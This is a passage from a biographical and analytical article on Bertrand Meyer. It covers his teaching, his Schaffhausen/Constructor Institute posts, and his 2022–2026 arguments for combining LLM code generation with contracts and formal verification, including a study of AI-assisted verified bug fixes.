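Programmers in these projects kept writing contracts, contrary to the common doubt that they would start and then give up. But Estler and colleagues chose projects that already had contracts, so their figures do not show how many programmers would adopt the method. The contracts may have been stable because what a piece of code must do outlasts any particular way of doing it. The reason may also be that most contracts are simple conditions, as Meyer had acknowledged in 2003, and these rarely need to change. A programmer who writes only such conditions gets some help from AutoTest, but the conditions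 fall far short of the specifications that the team wrote for EiffelBase 2.

### Teaching

Meyer taught introductory programming at ETH for 13 years straight, to some 6,000 students by his count in *AI for Smarties*. The course needed up to 25 laboratory groups, each with its own assistant. About 40 percent of first-year students failed the exams that decided whether they could continue, so the staff worded each question with great care.

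Meyer had set out his approach in a 1993 article, before he had such a course to teach. Beginners usually write tiny programs from scratch and work up to larger ones. He proposed an "inverted curriculum", a term he took from Bernie Cohen's work on teaching electrical engineering. Students start with a large library of finished components and use them to build something substantial. They gradually look inside the components, learn how they work and write their own. A beginner might start with a few lines that display a city's metro map and highlight a route on it, and only later read the code that finds the route.

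Contracts make this order of teaching practical. A student who can read an operation's precondition and postcondition can use it correctly without understanding the code behind it. Students can also use the contracts as models for describing their own work. Meyer turned the course into a textbook, *Touch of Class: Learning to Program Well with Objects and Contracts* (2009).

Meyer says that the idea met with resistance at first, and that many introductory courses now give students ready-made components from the first day. This adoption does not establish that students learn more this way. Meyer published his teaching research at specialist conferences, and says he learned from it how easily a teacher can become convinced of a "great" idea because the students liked it. He warns that few new ideas about education have worked in practice.

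His group also ran a course in which students from universities in several countries developed software together. The group built Codeboard, a website where students can write and run programs without installing anything.

### Organizations, other posts and honors

In 2005 Willy Zwaenepoel, Meyer's counterpart at the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, asked him how academic computer scientists could make themselves better heard in Switzerland. Meyer suggested that they think about Europe instead. They invited department heads from across the continent to Zurich that October, and the meeting led to Informatics Europe, an association of computer science departments and research laboratories. Meyer was its president until 2010. The association published comparisons of academic salaries, which showed that professors in some Western European countries earned more than four times as much as those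 in others. From 2004 Meyer also ran the LASER summer school on the island of Elba, where the lecturers included Tony Hoare and Barry Boehm.

He had particularly close ties with Russia, which he had visited as a young researcher in the 1970s. From 2011 to 2014 he headed, part-time, a software engineering laboratory at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. He later held posts in Toulouse and at Innopolis, a new Russian university whose future teachers ETH had helped train. In his 2017 history of the chair, he wrote that people understand such a group only after leaving it and "attempting in vain to recreate similar conditions" elsewhere.

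The University of York gave Meyer an honorary doctorate in 2015. ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering section of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave him its educator award in 2017, and the International Federation for Information Processing made him one of its first fellows in 2019. He also had an honorary doctorate from ITMO, which his Academia Europaea entry dates to 2006 and other accounts to 2004. He returned it in 2022. The timing suggests he was protesting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but he is not known to have given that reason.

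### Schaffhausen

Meyer's next post was at a new private university, the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology (SIT). Serg Bell, the founder of the software company Acronis, decided to create it in Schaffhausen, a town in northern Switzerland that did not have a university. Meyer was its first faculty member and its provost, the head of academic affairs. Times Higher Education described him at the time as scientific leader and acting provost.

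SIT's founders hoped that within 15 years it would have more than 30 research chairs, 2,100 students on the main campus, 21,000 on other campuses and 210,000 online, and would rank among the world's top 50 universities. They started with eight students, whom they sent to partner universities in Singapore and Pittsburgh. The first class of the institute's own master's degree in computer science and software engineering had to start remotely because of Covid.

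In 2021 SIT bought a majority stake in Jacobs University, a much larger private university in Bremen, Germany. Bell then combined the two institutions and related companies in his Constructor Group. Jacobs University became Constructor University, and SIT became the Constructor Institute, later the Constructor Institute of Technology. Manuel Oriol, who had been a senior researcher in Meyer's group at ETH, joined the institute in September 2022 and later became its president. According to the institute's *Prof. Manuel Oriol takes the helm as President*, the provost was to report to him.

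In further research on verification, Meyer and Li Huang worked on a practical weakness of tools like AutoProof. A failed proof leaves the programmer unsure whether the program is wrong or the prover needs help. Their method takes the values for which the proof failed and turns them into a test. If the test fails when the program runs, the bug is real. They applied for a patent on the method in 2022.

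On 10 July 2025 the institute announced that it planned to leave Schaffhausen in 2026. It had applied to the Swiss Accreditation Council for institutional accreditation, which, as e2-news' *Accreditation of higher education institutions in Switzerland* explains, an institution needs to call itself a university or receive federal subsidies. The institute called the Council's response "a decisive factor" in the decision to leave (Constructor Institute of Technology, 2025). It said that it strongly disagreed with the Council's comments, which by its account concerned quality control and financial sustainability, not academic quality. It also said that it was leaving "rather than continue with the application process", which implies that the Council had not yet formally refused accreditation.

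The management also cited its failure to agree with the canton and the city on land and buildings for a campus of up to 1,000 students, and said that Swiss immigration rules made it hard to recruit from abroad. By then 52 students had graduated. Even without the Council's objections, the institute was very far from its founders' plans and would have needed hundreds of millions of francs for a campus.

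It is not clear whether the closure is complete. OnlineInfo.ch's *Németh Dr. Janka*, a public-records extract on the institute's director, still listed the institute's company as active on 17 June 2026. A company can remain on the register after its teaching has stopped, so the listing does not show that the institute changed its plan.

Meyer's own position is also uncertain. *Bio* still lists him as provost, but it also announces a book "to be published in May of 2022", so much of it is years old. His Academia Europaea entry is better evidence that he was still provost in December 2024. Constructor University's *Prof. Dr. Bertrand Meyer* lists him as adjunct professor of computer science, but it is out of date too, since it describes publications from 2023 as forthcoming. He may have held both posts at once. The biographical note to his 2026 interview on *AI for Smarties* mentions neither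 post and describes him as professor emeritus at ETH Zurich and chief technology officer of Eiffel Software.

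## How he came to write about AI and programming, 2022 to 2026

### First reactions to ChatGPT

Meyer came back to AI in 2022 as a user of ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and program code. In his first article about it, he tested whether ChatGPT could find a function from examples. He gave it the values 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5, and then 35 for the input 6, where squaring would give 36. ChatGPT answered with the squaring function anyway. When he pointed out the 35, it wrote a long chain of separate cases, which matched the examples without finding any pattern in them. He objected to the style, and ChatGPT proposed

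n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6

Meyer found this "rather impressive", but the formula is wrong. For the input 2 it gives 2 × 3 × 5 / 6 = 5 instead of 4, and for 6 it gives 91 instead of 35. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, pointed this out in *Programming AIs worry me* (Computer Things, 2023). He was struck that Meyer, of all people, had missed the mistake, as had all but one of the 48 people who discussed Meyer's article on Hacker News. Wayne concluded that AI turns programmers into proofreaders, and that people proofread badly. Meyer could have caught the error by running the formula on his own seven examples, so the episode also supports the use of automatic checks, which Wayne mentioned as a possible answer.

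By June 2023 Meyer was saying that he would write that article differently. Matt Welsh had argued in Communications of the ACM that people would soon train models instead of writing programs. Meyer replied in *AI Does Not Help Programmers* that he had looked for ways to use ChatGPT in his own programming and "found almost nothing". He accepted that a beginner could get a useful prototype from it. For professional work he wanted an assistant to catch his mistakes, and he complained that he instead got "a cocky graduate student", well read and polite but unreliable.

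He tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, with binary search, the example from his thesis. He gave it a faulty version and asked whether it was correct. ChatGPT explained how the program fails on a two-element table and, without being asked, supplied a replacement with a different bug. Meyer reported the bug, and ChatGPT apologized and produced a third version. He did not check that one, because patching one failing case after another is a poor way to reach a correct program. When he complained about this approach, ChatGPT responded with an explanation of loop invariants.

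This was one conversation with one model in May 2023, and Meyer himself said that he might be mistaking early problems for permanent limits. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the test is only of historical interest, but the article helps explain his later position. Meyer thought a nearly right answer was good enough for a marketing brochure or a translation, but not for a program that buys and sells shares. He predicted that to serve professional programmers, AI would have to bring about a "renaissance" of formal specification and verification. A reader commenting on Hackaday (2023) similarly suggested that AI-based proof might make bug-free software affordable.

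### The bug-fixing experiment

In 2025 Meyer and five colleagues at the Constructor Institute ran an experiment, reported in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025). They gave volunteers nine faulty Eiffel classes and two hours to correct them. One class had an absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. Another described a clock, with a precondition that let callers set the hour to 24 although the class invariant required it to be below 24. AutoProof, the prover from Meyer's group at ETH, checked each correction against the contracts, so nobody had to rely on tests to decide whether a fix was right.

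Of 29 volunteers, 25 took part. The researchers had assigned the volunteers to groups at random. The four who did not take part were all in the AI group, so 10 people worked with an LLM and 15 without. The invitation mentioned only research on program verification. Participants shared their screens, and the team watched about 50 hours of recordings.

The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted table. Novices did clearly better with AI, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. People who knew Eiffel very well may have been an exception, since they seemed to pick out the good suggestions quickly.

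The recordings showed participants losing time in what the team called a "hallucination loop": the LLM suggests a plausible but wrong correction, the proof fails, the programmer asks for an improvement, and the exchange continues in the wrong direction until the programmer gives up. Participants sent 2.8 prompts on average for a task they solved and 3.6 for one they did not. Half never pasted the LLM's code into their program, and pasted code ended up in a final solution only once. The most successful participants gave the LLM both the code and the prover's output, and decided for themselves which changes to accept.

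Huang and colleagues considered the sample too small for detailed statistical analysis. The choice of model is a more serious limit for a reader today. They promised "state-of-the-art LLMs" in their introduction, but everyone in the AI group used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, through a chat window. Participants had to copy code and error messages between the chat and the prover by hand, whereas a current coding agent can run a prover itself and try again when the proof fails. Huang and colleagues also cite a field study of about 5,000 developers in which those with AI tools completed 26 percent more tasks, although no prover checked that work. Their own results are good evidence that a weak model can mislead people in this way, but they don't show how often strong models do. Meyer announced the study on his blog under the headline "More sizzle than steak?"

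### From probable to provable

Meyer wrote his main article on AI and programming between August and October 2025, posted it in November, and revised it the following April without changing the argument. Communications of the ACM had published it by early June 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering*. The article is about vibe coding, in which someone produces software by describing it to an AI tool and accepting the code it writes. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) recalled that people had announced the end of programming with COBOL in the 1960s and with several other technologies since. The article is more favorable to AI than his 2023 article, and Meyer says early on that he wants to support the use of AI in software engineering.

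He first argues that writing a prompt is a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a program must do. People who promise that you will "just" state what you need overlook one of the hardest parts of the job. Teams have usually managed with incomplete and slightly wrong requirements because programmers used common sense to fill the gaps. Meyer thinks this will no longer work if AI generates the code, since correctly generated code does what the requirements state, "rightly or wrongly".

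Here he underestimates LLMs. As Essence of Software points out, they are attractive for programming because they take a vague specification and fill in the details from context, much as a programmer does. But an LLM may not resolve an ambiguity as the user expected, so Meyer's concern about requirements remains.

The second argument is that LLMs compute a likely answer, not a certain one. Meyer illustrates the difference with a 1980s grant proposal by Tony Hoare for "provably" correct systems, in which a typo changed the word to "probably". A medical imaging tool that is wrong less often than the best doctors is an improvement, but Meyer holds that software is different because a program either works or is useless. He limits this claim to ordinary business software and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. For casual programs, such as a demonstration for investors, he calls what AI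 has achieved "spectacular".

He then adds a calculation from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). If a system has N modules, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all are correct is p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. With p = 99.9 percent,

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37
0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007

so a system of 1,000 such modules has a 37 percent chance of being entirely correct, and one of 5,000 has a chance of less than 1 percent. To give 1,000 modules a 99 percent chance, each would have to be correct with a probability of about 99.999 percent.

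The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to code written by people, which was Dijkstra's subject. If an AI tool makes fewer mistakes per module than a human team, the same calculation favors the tool. The result also depends on the modules' errors being independent, a condition Meyer mentions in a parenthesis. Suppose instead that the modules are either all correct or all wrong, because they rest on one shared assumption that holds 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is then 99.9 percent. Real systems lie somewhere between these cases, so the formula alone can't determine their reliability.

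The first point in Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez's 2026 critique concerned independence, and he cited a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. They tested a different arrangement, in which several people write the same program separately so that a system can compare the results. The experiment showed that such versions tend to fail on the same inputs, which casts doubt on independence in general but does not measure how faults in different modules of one system are related. The question matters again because LLMs make extra versions easy to produce. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure independence and applies it to 224 problems and twelve models.

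Sepulveda-Jimenez also rejects the idea that a program either works or is useless. A program can be correct for all but a tiny share of the inputs it receives. He considers this normal for business software, and he is right. Companies run software with known bugs every day, and Meyer himself writes that a team ships once it has fixed the "critical" ones.

### AI drafts, a prover checks

Meyer's remedy is to accept AI's proposals only if a prover verifies them. The programmer and the AI tool write a little of the specification and a little of the code, in either order, and run the prover. If the proof fails, they correct one or the other and try again. AI can also draft the contracts, which he calls "vibe-contracting". He expects it to be especially helpful with loop invariants and class invariants, which many programmers find daunting. He suggests using AutoProof as the prover, or Dafny,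 a language with built-in contracts and its own verifier.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool for an operation that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The tool writes a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far, starting from 0. It also drafts a postcondition that the result is at least as large as every number in the list, and a loop invariant with the same condition for the numbers already seen. The prover accepts all this, yet for a list containing only –3 and –5 the operation returns 0. Somebody has to notice that the postcondition should also require the result to be in the list. With that condition added, the proof fails, and the tool has to correct the code, for example by starting from the first number in the list.

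Proved code can therefore still be wrong if its contract is wrong. Meyer acknowledges that AI can now produce false specifications as well as false code, that formal requirements are as hard to write as programs, and that provers are still hard to use. He relies on "human insight and common sense" to catch the errors that the tools miss.

Sepulveda-Jimenez agrees with this general direction but objects to Meyer's view that hallucinations are essential to modern AI. He argues that if a system releases only output that a verifier has accepted, hallucinations disappear as far as the verifier's logic is concerned. Meyer proposes the same filter, so the two disagree less than this suggests. Sepulveda-Jimenez also raises a problem that Meyer mentions only briefly. If related models write both the contract and the code, they may make the same mistake in both. For example, a bank might charge a fee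 on withdrawals "above 500", and the model might interpret this as "500 or more" each time. The proof would succeed because the code matched the contract, but the bank would wrongly charge customers who withdrew exactly 500. Meyer is not known to have replied to the critique.

As chief technology officer of Eiffel Software, he also has a commercial interest in the remedy, since Eiffel is one of the few languages with contracts and a prover ready for use. He disclosed this role in his 2023 article, but the preprint of the later article gives only his ETH address. He favored contracts long before he began writing about LLMs. In a November 2025 note on an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, Meyer asked "Where were the contracts?" and admitted that he might sound like a broken record.

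But people without a stake in Eiffel have reached similar conclusions. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, summarized Kleppmann's case and pointed to promising results at JetBrains Research with an LLM in three verification languages, none of them Eiffel. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, set out a research plan for combining automatic programming with verification. Meyer's stake in Eiffel is a reason for caution about his choice of tools, but the idea of combining AI programming with verification has wide support.

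### What machine-checked mathematics leaves open

AI developers have already used this combination of a model and a checker for mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI systems have since proved new research results in Lean.

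These results support the remedy's central idea that the final proof is certain however many wrong steps the LLM takes, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. They also show that AI can supply far harder proofs than the loop invariants Meyer hoped for, so the difficulty of finding proofs is becoming a weaker reason not to verify software.

AI provers such as AlphaProof do not help much with specifications. People had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof could start, which was possible because each problem is only a few sentences long and mathematicians agree on what it means. A payroll system has to follow tax law, employment contracts and local custom, all of which change, and no one has a complete list of the rules. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. This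 is difficult even for small programs. Daniel Jackson, who wrote Essence of Software, asked ChatGPT to draw a family tree from his father's text file and at first showed it just one entry. Someone would have to decide how such a program should handle details like second marriages and missing dates before anyone could prove it correct. For much everyday software, people make these decisions only after they have seen a first version.

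### Intelligence, skill and a book

Meyer gave a keynote on verification and AI at the ICTSS (2025) testing conference. He was also organizing a workshop on the same theme in Villebrumier, France, and Mosser (2025) circulated the call for papers in *VERIFAI-26*. In February 2026 he turned to the broader question of whether AI is intelligent. In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, he answered people such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who say that AI only imitates intelligence because it does not understand.

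Meyer starts from what AI systems do. They complete "The capital of France is", translate "he sees her" into English with the right pronouns, and can explain the grammar when asked. He argues that if a system gives every sign of being intelligent, those who deny it have to produce the evidence. Silly mistakes do not count as evidence, he says, because intelligent people make them too. Voltaire thought that fossils were the remains of travelers' oyster picnics, and Newton put a needle in his own eye. He also argues that it does not matter that AI works differently from a brain, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Meyer asks for an experiment with clear criteria in which people succeed and AI fails.

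Meyer's opinion of LLMs had risen since 2023, when he called them smooth talkers and "not works of logic", but the essay does not contradict his case for verification. Clever people make mistakes too, which is why he had spent decades on ways to check their programs. Although he had earlier published advice on writing good technical definitions, he never defines intelligence in the essay, as a reader noted in the comments. This is its weak point, because without a definition nobody can say which experiment would settle the matter.

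The software architect Yannick Loth, in *AI Reasons. But What Makes Intelligence Valuable?*, replied that AI does reason, but that intelligence also requires a body and something at stake. Airplanes don't need flapping wings, he wrote, but they do need air, and for intelligence the equivalent of air is survival. The experiment he offers is survival itself: "we survive. LLMs don't." By his own account, every bacterium passes this test, so it separates living things from tools without measuring the abilities that Meyer had in mind. He and Meyer largely agree about what AI can do but disagree about what the word "intelligence" means.

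On 7 May 2026 Meyer spoke to members of the Association for Computing Machinery. In the announcement, *Software Verification in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he promised to combine tests with proofs, both supported by AI agents. His earlier article had left tests for another occasion. Listeners asked whether AI could draft formal specifications with so little training data, whether he would build AI into AutoProof, and how programmers would learn to spot mistakes they had never made. One said he already used a mix of agents, automatic review and formal proof. In *Questions and answers on AI and verification*, Meyer (2026) posted the questions that summer and promised answers, most of which were still to come. By 16 November his blog had no newer post on AI.

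He had been busy with a book, *AI for Smarties*, which came out in July 2026. Its 17 chapters explain to general readers how modern AI works, including the mathematics. He wrote it because he kept meeting educated people who were fascinated by AI but could not say what a neuron in a neural network computes. One risk he discusses is that AI can write perfect prose around poor content, so good style is no longer a sign of careful thought.

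In his interview about *AI for Smarties*, Meyer says that AI has "fundamentally changed" programming within a couple of years and calls himself an enthusiast. He distinguishes L-advances, which level everyone up to the standard of the best professionals, from E-advances, which enhance the advantage of the best. In software, he says, AI is "definitely E-type". He expects good programmers to be more essential than ever and sees little room for incompetent ones. One of his reasons is that coding takes up only 10 to 20 percent of the effort in large industrial projects. He also insists that anyone developing software with AI must understand the code it produces. His own remedy, proof, does not require this much, since one purpose of a proof is to let people rely on code they have not studied line by line.

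The evidence for the E-type claim is mixed. In the field study of 5,000 developers, the less experienced gained the most from AI, and in an experiment by Meyer's own group, novices benefited while most experienced programmers did not. Both results suggest that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced programmers, though they come from older tools and mostly from small tasks. Meyer's distinction between kinds of software may explain part of the conflict. AI already lets people who cannot program make a casual application, but on a large business system someone still has to judge whether the requirements, contracts and design are right. AI may well make that skill more valuable.
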